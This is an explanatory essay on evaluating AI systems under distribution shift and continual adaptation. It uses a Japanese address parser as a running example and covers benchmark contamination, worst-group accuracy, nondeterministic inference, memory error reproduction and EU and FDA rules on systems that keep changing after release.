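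Both methods require control over the training data, which a company that uses someone else's language model doesn't have. It can instead write test problems that no model has trained on, like the unpublished olympiad problems that Sánchez and colleagues used.

But writing new problems takes a lot of expert work. Majmudar, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Rosetta to Match-Up*, counted 206 languages in 235 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad (UKLO), and 186 of those languages occurred only once. To produce puzzles with less work, they shuffled the translations in 96 existing puzzles that had paired foreign sentences with English translations, so that the solver had to match them up. The new puzzles reuse the original sentences, so a model that had memorized the original puzzle could still have an advantage.

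### Disguising known problems

In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the languages in 82 UKLO problems. They removed the languages' names and other clues to where people speak them, and respelled the foreign words by swapping letters. Each problem has up to six respelled versions, which brings the benchmark to 6,995 question-and-answer pairs.

The swaps must preserve the puzzle's logic. In Turkish, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after a word whose last vowel is e or i, and *-suz* after o or u. A respelling can swap the pair (e, i) with the pair (o, u), because the suffix vowel still matches the vowel before it. Swapping e with o alone would break up the pairs and could make the rule impossible to find. The researchers wrote separate swapping rules for every problem, and two olympiad medalists confirmed that a sample of the respelled problems could still be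 solved the same way.

The best models got about 59% of answers exactly right on the original problems. On the respelled ones, GPT-5 scored highest, at 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came next, at 44% with step-by-step reasoning, but scored only 30% without it. When the researchers counted only the version of each question on which a model did worst, GPT-5's score fell to 29%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better, given that Claude Opus 4.8 reached gold-medal level at the 2026 olympiad.

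Part of the drop comes from the strange spelling, which also makes the problems harder for people. In a randomized trial with 172 participants, respelling six easy problems lowered scores by about 6 percentage points. It lowered the models' average on the same problems by about 9 points, though models that reason step by step lost only about as much as people did.

Prior knowledge of the languages seems to explain much of the remaining drop in scores after respelling. Scores fell most in widely spoken languages, including by 59 points on the Japanese problem. GPT-4o still answered some of the original questions when the researchers removed the examples needed to solve them. For instance, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" using Welsh it had learned in training. Respelling cut its score without the examples from 8% to 2%.

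Scores also fell on five UKLO problems that were still unpublished, from 25% to 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 16% to 9% for GPT-4o. Five problems is a small sample, but the models could not have memorized the answers, so the drop more likely reflects knowledge of the languages.

The address company could disguise addresses in a similar way, for example by changing 東京都渋谷区渋谷2丁目21-1 to 東京都沢橋区沢橋2丁目21-1, which is in an invented ward. The endings 都, 区 and 丁目 have to stay, because they are the evidence for the correct parse. A parser that handles only the real address is probably relying on its memory of Shibuya. The company would need to add the invented ward to its gazetteer for the test, or the gazetteer check would reject a correct parse.

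### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. Public benchmarks tend to become contaminated as people copy the questions to other websites and discuss the answers. Developers also choose between versions of a model by comparing their benchmark scores, which can fit the model to the test even if it never trains on the questions. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) argue that keeping a benchmark closed only delays some of these problems, and propose sealed exams instead.

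One way to look for contamination is to remove information that a model needs and see whether it still gets the answer. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) did this with 53 UKLO puzzles. For each translated example in a puzzle, their program counts the questions that need a word found only in that example, then deletes the example with the highest count. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions depend on it. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one example like this.

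The researchers told three models to use only the information in the prompt and to answer "N/A" when it wasn't enough. They tested each model on 106 puzzles, half with the most damaging deletion and half with a random one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 21 puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash on two and GPT-5.4 on none. Claude abstained about as often after random deletions as after damaging ones, so it wasn't reliably detecting the missing information.

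On 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version with some material deleted as on the original, even though it had judged the altered version unsolvable when shown the answer key. The score didn't change on 14 of these puzzles, which could be because Gemini had memorized the answers or because the deletion affected only questions it had already got wrong. On the other seven, the score rose, in one case from 70% to 90%. Memorization doesn't explain the rise well, because Gemini would have remembered the same answers before the deletion. The researchers ran each puzzle only once, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

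Even with a private test, if engineers fix the parser each time it fails on one of the test's 200 Japanese addresses, its score on those 200 will rise faster than its accuracy on other Japanese addresses. The company should keep a second set of addresses that nobody looks at until the system is finished.

### What an average hides

Suppose 98% of the company's addresses are Western and its parser gets 99.7% of them right. The other 2% are Japanese, and it gets 43% of those right. Its overall accuracy is:

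0.98 × 99.7% + 0.02 × 43% ≈ 98.6%

The parser gets most Japanese addresses wrong, even though its overall accuracy of about 98.6% looks excellent. In 10,000 addresses, it makes about 29 errors on the 9,800 Western ones and 114 on the 200 Japanese ones, so Japanese addresses account for 2% of the traffic and about 80% of the errors.

Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem by reporting only the lowest score of any group:

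worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g / inputs in g)

WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets with realistic distribution shifts, helped make it common to measure performance under such shifts. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes three of its tests. In the first, a model identifies animals in photos from cameras that were not used in training. In the second, it finds tumors in tissue from a new hospital. In the third, it trains on satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013, is tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and is scored by its accuracy in the region of the world where it is least accurate.

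The worst group can look bad by chance if the groups are small. If a parser were 90% accurate in each of 50 countries and the company tested 20 addresses per country, there would be an 89% chance that at least one country scored 75% or lower. The company should therefore report the size of each group and retest the worst one with new addresses.

### When familiar accuracy predicts unfamiliar accuracy

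Miller and colleagues trained thousands of image models and tested each one on both familiar and shifted data. Shifted accuracy was usually lower, but it was often very predictable. The results fell close to a straight line after the researchers rescaled both accuracies:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so it stretches differences near 100%. The slope a and intercept b depend on the two datasets. The line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models for one pair of image datasets, and 98.4% among 162 models for the satellite images.

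Suppose that a = 1 and b = −1 for a set of address parsers tested on a new country. A parser with 97.7% accuracy on familiar addresses should then get 84.1% right in the new country. If it actually gets 90% right, it has an effective robustness of 5.9 percentage points:

effective robustness = actual shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy predicted by the line

A parser that gets better everywhere moves along the line, and its effective robustness stays at zero. A positive value means the parser does better on the new country than its general accuracy would predict.

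Accuracy on familiar data doesn't always predict accuracy on new data. In the tumor test, models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals had accuracies at the new hospital ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

A line can also hold on average but fail for a large part of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of examples on which models with higher familiar accuracy did worse. When the task was labeling online comments as toxic or not, one such set contained about half of the 52,823 shifted comments. For chest X-rays, one contained about three quarters of the shifted images. A search like this is bound to find some unusual examples, but the researchers tested each set on models they hadn't used to choose it, and sets of random or especially hard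 examples didn't show the same reversal.

When better accuracy on familiar data doesn't carry over to unfamiliar data, the model has probably learned shortcuts that work only on the familiar kind. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that in many benchmarks, accuracy on familiar and shifted data rises together only because these shortcuts still work on the shifted data. For example, an address parser that treats the first number as the house number would still be right for many addresses in New Zealand but not for those in Tokyo. A company that tested it only on New Zealand addresses could wrongly conclude that improving accuracy on Western addresses would also improve it on Japanese ones.

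Errors in the training labels can make this worse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the relation reversed when image models trained on data with both shortcuts and many wrong labels. In one experiment, stopping training before the models fitted all the wrong labels kept the relation positive.

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that a language model's prediction error on familiar text was a better guide to its error on shifted data than measures of how its vectors are arranged. A model that does well on one shifted test may still do poorly on another.

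Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained models to judge how two sentences are logically related, then tested them on seven other datasets. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. They also subtracted the accuracy expected from performance on familiar data, much as effective robustness does, and checked whether the remainders for different datasets rose and fell together during training. For some pairs of datasets, the remainders moved together in one model and in opposite directions in another. The study covers one task and fairly old models.

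ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on tests designed around unfamiliar tasks. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the leading models' 98.5%, but it scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6.2 scored 100%. Because a good score on one unfamiliar test doesn't guarantee a good score on another, the company should test on several unfamiliar countries that differ from its training data in different ways, such as script, order and missing fields.

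### Estimating accuracy without labels

After release, the company has plenty of addresses but few correct parses to compare its results with. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the parser's average confidence:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ (confidence in parse i)

A parser's average confidence is a reliable estimate of its accuracy on new data only if the parser is calibrated on that data, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. If it is 90% confident in its Japanese parses and gets 43% right, the estimate is more than twice the true accuracy.

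A probe trained to predict a model's errors can be more accurate than the model's own confidence, but it may lose that advantage under distribution shift. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's program was correct, then tested them on a different programming language. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the probes' AUROC (where guessing gives 0.5) fell from 0.886 to 0.779. This was only about 0.05 higher than the AUROC of the model's own confidence, and the probes were no better than confidence for another model.

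Results were better in *Legible Failures* (2026), which looked at errors in matching up items of information in a prompt. In all six models tested, a probe trained once beat the model's own confidence when the names, the filler text or the amount of interfering information changed. These were changes to one aspect of the same task, which is probably easier for a probe than a new language. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) helps explain the failures. Probes trained on the new data still worked well, so the information about correctness was still in the model's vectors but was encoded differently. Retraining a probe requires labels, which the company was trying to avoid.

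Another possible signal is how widely a model's internal vectors spread out. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) grouped questions so that each group had a chosen share of correct answers, and found that groups with a higher share had a wider spread, even on quite different datasets. On one dataset, as the share of correct answers dropped from 100% to 30%, the spread fell by 15% in an eight-billion-parameter model but by only 2% in a one-billion-parameter model. A narrowing spread could warn that accuracy is falling, but estimating accuracy as a percentage would still take some labeled data.

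The company can also compare several parsers. If each address has only one correct parse, at least one of two parsers must be wrong whenever they disagree. So if they disagree on 40% of addresses, their average error rate is at least 20%.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows how to estimate the accuracy itself. When accuracy followed a line, the rate at which pairs of models agreed usually followed a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so the company could fit that line to many pairs of parsers and use it to convert a parser's accuracy on familiar data into an estimate for Japan. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1, 97.7% accuracy on familiar data would again give an estimate of 84.1%.

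The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line on the new data, which the company can't confirm without labels. It also fails if the parsers make the same mistakes, because they then agree on wrong answers, such as labeling Shibuya as a street.

Some shifts don't change the text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that changes in variables a model can't observe can make an evaluation misleading. Suppose the company starts delivering in Hiroshima Prefecture as well as Tokyo. Both have a city called 府中市, and customers may type the name without a prefecture, so the same text now sometimes refers to a different city. Neither the parser's confidence nor agreement between parsers would necessarily change.

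Checking a small random sample is usually worth the money. At $1 per address, a person could check a parser's output for 100 Japanese addresses for $100. If the parser got 43 right, its true accuracy would probably lie between 33% and 53%, which is precise enough to show that it isn't ready for Japan.

### A test for a system that adapts

A single accuracy figure isn't enough for a system that changes as people use it. The company would need to measure at least five things.

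In a **control without adaptation**, the same model processes the same addresses with its notes, templates and updates turned off. The basic instructions must stay the same, because better instructions alone can raise accuracy.

Accuracy after each new example shows how quickly the system learns. After each correction, the company saves a copy of the system and tests that copy on a fixed set of other addresses, so that the system itself doesn't learn from the test.

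**Retention** is accuracy on formats the system could already handle. Tamang and colleagues include backward and forward transfer among the measures researchers use for this kind of learning:

backward transfer = accuracy on old formats after adapting − accuracy before
forward transfer = accuracy on formats not yet corrected after adapting − accuracy before

Results can vary with the order of the corrections because an early correction can affect how the system interprets later ones. The company could run the same 20 corrections in 20 random orders and report the average and the worst result.

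Measuring **correct abstention** requires pairs of addresses, following Majmudar and Filatova's design. One address in each pair, such as 東京都府中市, has all the necessary information, and the other lacks something essential, such as the prefecture. The system should parse the first and decline the second. Counting both kinds of mistake prevents a system from scoring well by declining everything, and an error-coverage curve can show the results at different thresholds.

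The table gives invented results for the address parser, averaged over the 20 orders. All the corrections are for Tokyo addresses.

| Corrections received | Tokyo accuracy | Kyoto accuracy | Western accuracy | Incomplete addresses declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 43% | 30% | 99.7% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 31% | 99.7% | 55% |
| 5 | 82% | 35% | 99.6% | 40% |
| 20 | 91% | 38% | 98.5% | 20% |

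Tokyo accuracy more than doubles, but Kyoto accuracy rises by only eight points, so the parser has mostly learned the Tokyo format. It also guesses at more of the incomplete addresses instead of declining them.

The small drop in Western accuracy can outweigh the gain on Tokyo addresses when most addresses are Western. If 98% of addresses are Western and 2% are from Tokyo, overall accuracy rises from 98.6% to 99.2% after five corrections, then falls to 98.4% after 20. The parser has its best Tokyo score after 20 corrections, but by then it is slightly less accurate overall than one that never adapted.

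Detecting such a drop takes a large test set. On 1,000 Western addresses, a system would make about three errors at 99.7% accuracy and about six at 99.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. On 10,000 addresses, it would make about 30 and 60, a difference much less likely to be chance. The Tokyo set can be much smaller, because 200 addresses are plenty to distinguish 43% accuracy from 82%.

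## What adaptation costs in reliability and predictability

An adaptive parser's output depends on both what the customer types and what the parser has stored. This makes the parser harder to test than a fixed one, and its mistakes harder to notice and reproduce.

### Fixed and adaptive systems

A fixed system computes its output y from the input x alone:

y = f(x)

An adaptive system also uses its adaptation state s, such as its current templates, notes or weights, and updates that state after each input:

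yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ)
sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, xₜ, yₜ, cₜ)

Here U is the update procedure and cₜ is a correction or other feedback, if any arrives.

Suppose a customer's address in a Japanese district without chōme ends in 5-12, meaning block 5, building 12. On Monday, the parser has a template for this pattern and reads the address correctly. That night, it merges the template with the one for three-number addresses such as 2-21-1 Shibuya. The merge changes s but not f, and when the customer types the same address on Tuesday, the parser returns chōme 5, block 12.

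If a fixed parser scores 98% on a test, the result holds until someone changes the parser or customers start sending different kinds of addresses. An adaptive parser's score applies only to the state it was in during the test. If each of 20 notes may or may not be stored, there are about a million possible sets of notes (2²⁰), too many for the company to test. Most of these sets probably behave alike, so trying 20 random orders of corrections gives a fair idea of the typical result. But if 1% of orders lead to a bad state, there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that the 20 trials include none of them.

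If an address parser adapts as it runs, an engineer who investigates Tuesday's error on Friday may not be able to reproduce it. The parser may have changed its templates since then and may now get the address right, so the engineer can't tell whether the fault is gone or will come back with the next update. To reproduce the error, the company needs a copy of Tuesday's stored state, the model version and the full prompt, including any retrieved notes.

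### Errors that look like correct answers

Suppose the merged template misreads 2% of the company's 10,000 daily requests, producing 200 wrong parses a day, or 6,000 a month. The wrong records have numbers in their number fields and valid postal codes, so they all pass format checks. If the parser had crashed on those 200 addresses instead, an ordinary alert would probably have gone off within the hour.

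Random checks can miss the problem too. A reviewer who checks 50 parses a day has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of these errors on the first day (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). But if the parser already gets 1.4% of addresses wrong for other reasons, the reviewer finds one of those errors on about half of all days, so one more doesn't stand out. The reviewer also has to know which districts have chōme to recognize the mistake. A gazetteer check would catch it immediately if the gazetteer included that information.

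Language models have similar trouble finding errors in their own stored notes. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of a 30-billion-parameter model and tracked them through later conversations. Wrong values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. Without feedback, the model detected no error in two thirds of these cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the error to the step that wrote the answer, because the record seemed to support that answer. It did better when the memory search had missed a record, identifying the cause 71% of the time. The experiment covered only 20 scenes, so these percentages are rough.

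### The order and format of examples

An update can change how a parser reads unrelated addresses. If the parser retrieves three similar examples for each request, a new example from Tokyo may replace one from Kyoto or change the order of the three.

The order of examples greatly affected early models' accuracy. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 study in which reordering the examples alone changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. A 2022 study found that bad orders could bring accuracy close to random guessing.

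Li and colleagues tested how much the order of examples still matters in newer models, using ten sets of examples, each in ten random orders. Reordering the examples produced an average standard deviation in accuracy of 2.0 percentage points, and replacing them produced 2.3. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 against 2.0). With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten orders typically differ by about 6 points. All the tests were in English, and none of the models was a leading commercial one.

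A company can look for a good order by testing many orders on labeled examples, and about 250 examples were enough in these experiments. But the best order for grade-school math problems did no better than a random one on competition math. An order that works well for Tokyo addresses may not help with Kyoto ones.

The swings can be much larger when a model processes many items in one prompt. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), the gap between the best and worst arrangement of the items was at least 40 percentage points for every model, and around 90 for Llama 4 Maverick. Models usually did best when the items with the most common label came first. The researchers deliberately grouped the items by label, so an ordinary list would probably cause less trouble. The company could avoid the problem by parsing one address per request, but it would pay for the same instructions every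 time.

The lower scores for JSON answers in the linguistics olympiad competition suggest that format also affects performance. Rewriting a glossary from sentences into a table could therefore change a parser's accuracy even if the facts stayed the same.

### Servers that vary at temperature zero

Even a system with no stored state can give different answers to the same input. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the token with the highest score, yet the same prompt can produce one text when the server processes it alone and another when it is batched with other requests. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that researchers have seen this in both commercial services and offline tests, and in the parsed answers as well as the raw text.

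The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. The order of the additions therefore affects the result, and the software on a graphics card varies the order to suit the size of the batch.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that each calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but the answers still vary because customers don't control which other requests share the server. In the notation above, even a fixed system is y = f(x, b), where b is the batch. Setting a random seed doesn't help, because none of this variation comes from random sampling.

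A rounding difference changes the model's choice only when the top two tokens are almost tied. If the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, a small change Δz in the difference between their scores changes the probability by about:

Δp ≈ p(1 − p)Δz

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so the same rounding error has about 25 times as much effect on an even choice as on a nearly certain one. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise measured significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none near 0 or 1. A parser that gives "street" and "city" similar probabilities for Shibuya is therefore more likely to change its answer than one reading "Main Street". A change in one token can also change the rest of the record.

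The number format affects the size of the variation. Many models run in bf16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested four small models in bf16 on contest math problems and found that the top token's probability typically varied by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points between server settings. In fp16, another 16-bit format, the variation was about 5 to 11 times smaller when researchers changed the number of graphics cards. This is roughly the expected reduction, because fp16 keeps three more binary digits and so rounds eight times more finely. However, fp16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, and some models produce larger ones internally.

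A more complete solution is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt such routines from the company Thinking Machines Lab. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) acknowledges that such systems can produce identical outputs every time, though with some drawbacks, and argues that variable output is valuable in itself. That argument is weak for address parsing, where there is usually one right answer.

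### Learning from its own mistakes

A system that stores its own outputs can learn from its errors as if they were correct. Suppose the parser gets a fraction a of addresses wrong by itself, saves every parse without checking it, and retrieves one saved parse as an example for each new address. If a fraction e of the saved parses are wrong, and a wrong example adds b to the chance of another error, the new error rate is:

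e_new = a + b × e

The error rate settles where e_new equals e, which gives e = a / (1 − b). If a is 2%, errors level off at 4% when b is 0.5 and at 20% when b is 0.9. The parser's own mistakes are equally common in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from copying. People can also corrupt stored state deliberately, for example by submitting false corrections.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared a driving agent that learned from its own stored decisions with a version that always retrieved correct ones. The agent that used its own decisions did worse from the start.

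Deleting a bad rule may not remove it permanently. Suppose an employee deletes the rule "in Japan, the first number is the chōme", but the parser has already saved thousands of addresses that it parsed with that rule. When it next looks for patterns in its records, it can infer the same rule again. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction".

Their remedy is to save only records of past attempts and their outcomes. When a new task arrives, the agent can write guidance from the relevant records, but it discards that guidance afterward. They tested this with three models on household tasks in a text simulation, online shopping and simple science experiments. The table shows success rates on new tasks, averaged over the nine combinations of model and test.

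| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a basic agent) | 40.6% |
| Rules it has inferred | 49.0% |
| Both rules and records of past attempts | 49.3% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

In a more direct comparison, agents wrote the same kinds of guidance but either kept or discarded it. Discarding it raised Llama 4 Scout's success on the household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7%. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a much stronger model on these tasks, success rose only from 92.7% to 96.0%. These results are good evidence that keeping inferred rules can hurt, but weaker evidence that it hurts because agents reproduce old errors, since Wang and colleagues found only associations between old and new faulty rules. Discarding guidance doesn't remove the risk entirely, because the guidance still affects the records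 the agent saves.

### The case for accepting these costs

The main argument for adaptation is that a fixed system keeps failing the same people. The fixed parser from the previous section would make about 114 errors a day on Japanese addresses. If it misreads a customer's address today, it will probably do so again on every future order. These errors are easy to reproduce, but that doesn't make them less harmful to the customer.

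The results from Wang and colleagues also support this argument, because every kind of memory in the table did better on average than no memory. There were exceptions with individual models. With Llama 4 Scout, for example, an older method that stores inferred rules succeeded on 7% of the household tasks, compared with 29% for the basic agent.

One reply is that a company can plan around predictable failures. If it knows that its parser can't handle Japanese addresses, it can send the 200 it receives each day to a person, at a total cost of $200. This is harder when the parser's weaknesses change with every update.

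Adaptation may also do little for the people a fixed system serves worst. Large groups of customers send more corrections, so the parser learns their formats first. In the invented test results for the address parser, 20 corrections from Tokyo raised accuracy in Kyoto by only eight points.

The strongest alternative is to collect corrections and release a tested update once a month. The parser would stay fixed between releases, but customers would have to wait for improvements. In the same invented results, five corrections raised Tokyo accuracy by 39 percentage points and lowered Western accuracy by 0.1. With 200 Tokyo addresses and 9,800 Western ones a day, the parser would make 78 fewer errors on Tokyo addresses and about 10 more on Western ones. Waiting 30 days would result in about 2,000 more errors overall.

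The bad template from earlier causes 200 errors a day, so one mistake of that size would take about ten days to cancel the benefit of adapting immediately. Whether adapting immediately is worthwhile depends largely on how quickly the company can find and undo a bad update.

### Controls and what they cost

| Control | How it helps | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned state | Engineers can replay an error and see which update caused it | Storage, including old copies of customers' data | Errors that nobody reports |
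| Rollback | Restores an earlier state within minutes | Loses good updates made since then | Wrong records already sent to other software |
| Trial run beside the live system | Shows which answers an update would change | Up to twice the computation, and a delay | Patterns too rare to occur during the trial |
| Human approval of new rules | Stops rules that are clearly wrong | Staff time, and a delay | Rules that look right but are too broad |
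| Fixed fallback | Gives a tested answer when the adaptive parser fails a check | Upkeep of a second system | Formats that the fallback can't parse either |

The company should start by saving a copy of the parser's state after each update and attaching its version number to every parse, because rollback depends on these versions. If it discovers the bad template after 12 days, re-parsing the 2,400 affected records would also remove the wrong examples from which the parser could relearn the rule. To keep the good updates from that period, the company could restore the old state and reapply everything except the bad merge, although later updates may turn out differently without it.

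A trial run greatly reduces the number of checks needed to find an error. The current and updated parsers both process live addresses, but the company uses only the current parser's output. The merged template would have changed 200 of 10,000 parses on the first day, all for the worse. A reviewer who looked only at changed parses would find an error on the first check, compared with an average of 50 checks if they picked parses at random.

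Variation from the server makes this comparison less clear. If it changes 0.5% of parses, the reviewer sees about 50 irrelevant differences a day. The 200 real ones still stand out, but the reviewer could easily miss an update that broke five addresses a day. Software that gives the same result for any batch size would remove most of this noise. The company should also run each update on a collection of old addresses, since a one-day trial won't include every rare format.

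Human reviewers can approve a wrong rule. According to *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, wrong records often enter memory even when people inspect the agent's work. The rule "the first number is the chōme" looks reasonable to someone thinking of 2-21-1 Shibuya. A reviewer would be more likely to notice where it fails if the screen also showed a sample of addresses that the rule would parse differently. To limit the delay from reviews, the company could apply a rule automatically if it would have changed fewer than ten of last month's parses, and require approval otherwise.

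The company can test these controls by planting a known error and seeing how long it lasts. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) describes four things to check after each later interaction: whether the error is still in memory, whether it appears in ordinary answers, whether a direct question brings it out, and whether it changes which answers the model prefers. The first and third checks matter because an error can stay in memory without showing up in answers until a relevant address comes in.

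### Legal rules on systems that change in use

The European Union's AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release under certain conditions. High-risk uses include hiring and some medical devices. An address parser for parcel deliveries probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that helped dispatch ambulances might.

Article 15 of the act requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. It also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, and these plans could include a fixed fallback.

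Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider planned them and described them in the technical documents for the first assessment. Recital 128, which explains the rule, applies it to systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

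The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains what a plan should contain. The current version dates from August 2025. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

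In its 2024 text, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe each planned change, how they will test it, and its benefits and risks. The plan should specify whether software or people will make the changes, how often, and whether every device will receive the same ones. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests setting limits on how far the device can change. If an update fails its tests and manufacturers can't resolve the failure, they should record it and not release the update.

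The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If a manufacturer compared each update only with the previous version and accepted losses of up to half a percentage point, ten updates could lose five points without failing a test.

Both sets of rules favor changes that a developer can describe in advance. The address company could easily write a plan to add templates for districts in an official gazetteer, as long as accuracy on Western addresses stayed above 99.5%. Such a plan is much harder to write for a model that rewrites its own notes after every task, because nobody can list those notes in advance. The developer would have to set limits on the model's measured performance instead.

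In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that these devices can give different outputs for similar inputs and make errors that seem credible, and that testing every possible input is impractical. The discussion paper considers accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. It suggests measures such as trial runs alongside normal care, repeated benchmark tests and reviews of sample outputs by clinicians.

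The discussion paper isn't guidance, and the comment period closed on October 19, 2026. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. She also criticizes the discussion paper for not explaining how manufacturers should set pass marks for devices that have variable outputs and may change continuously.
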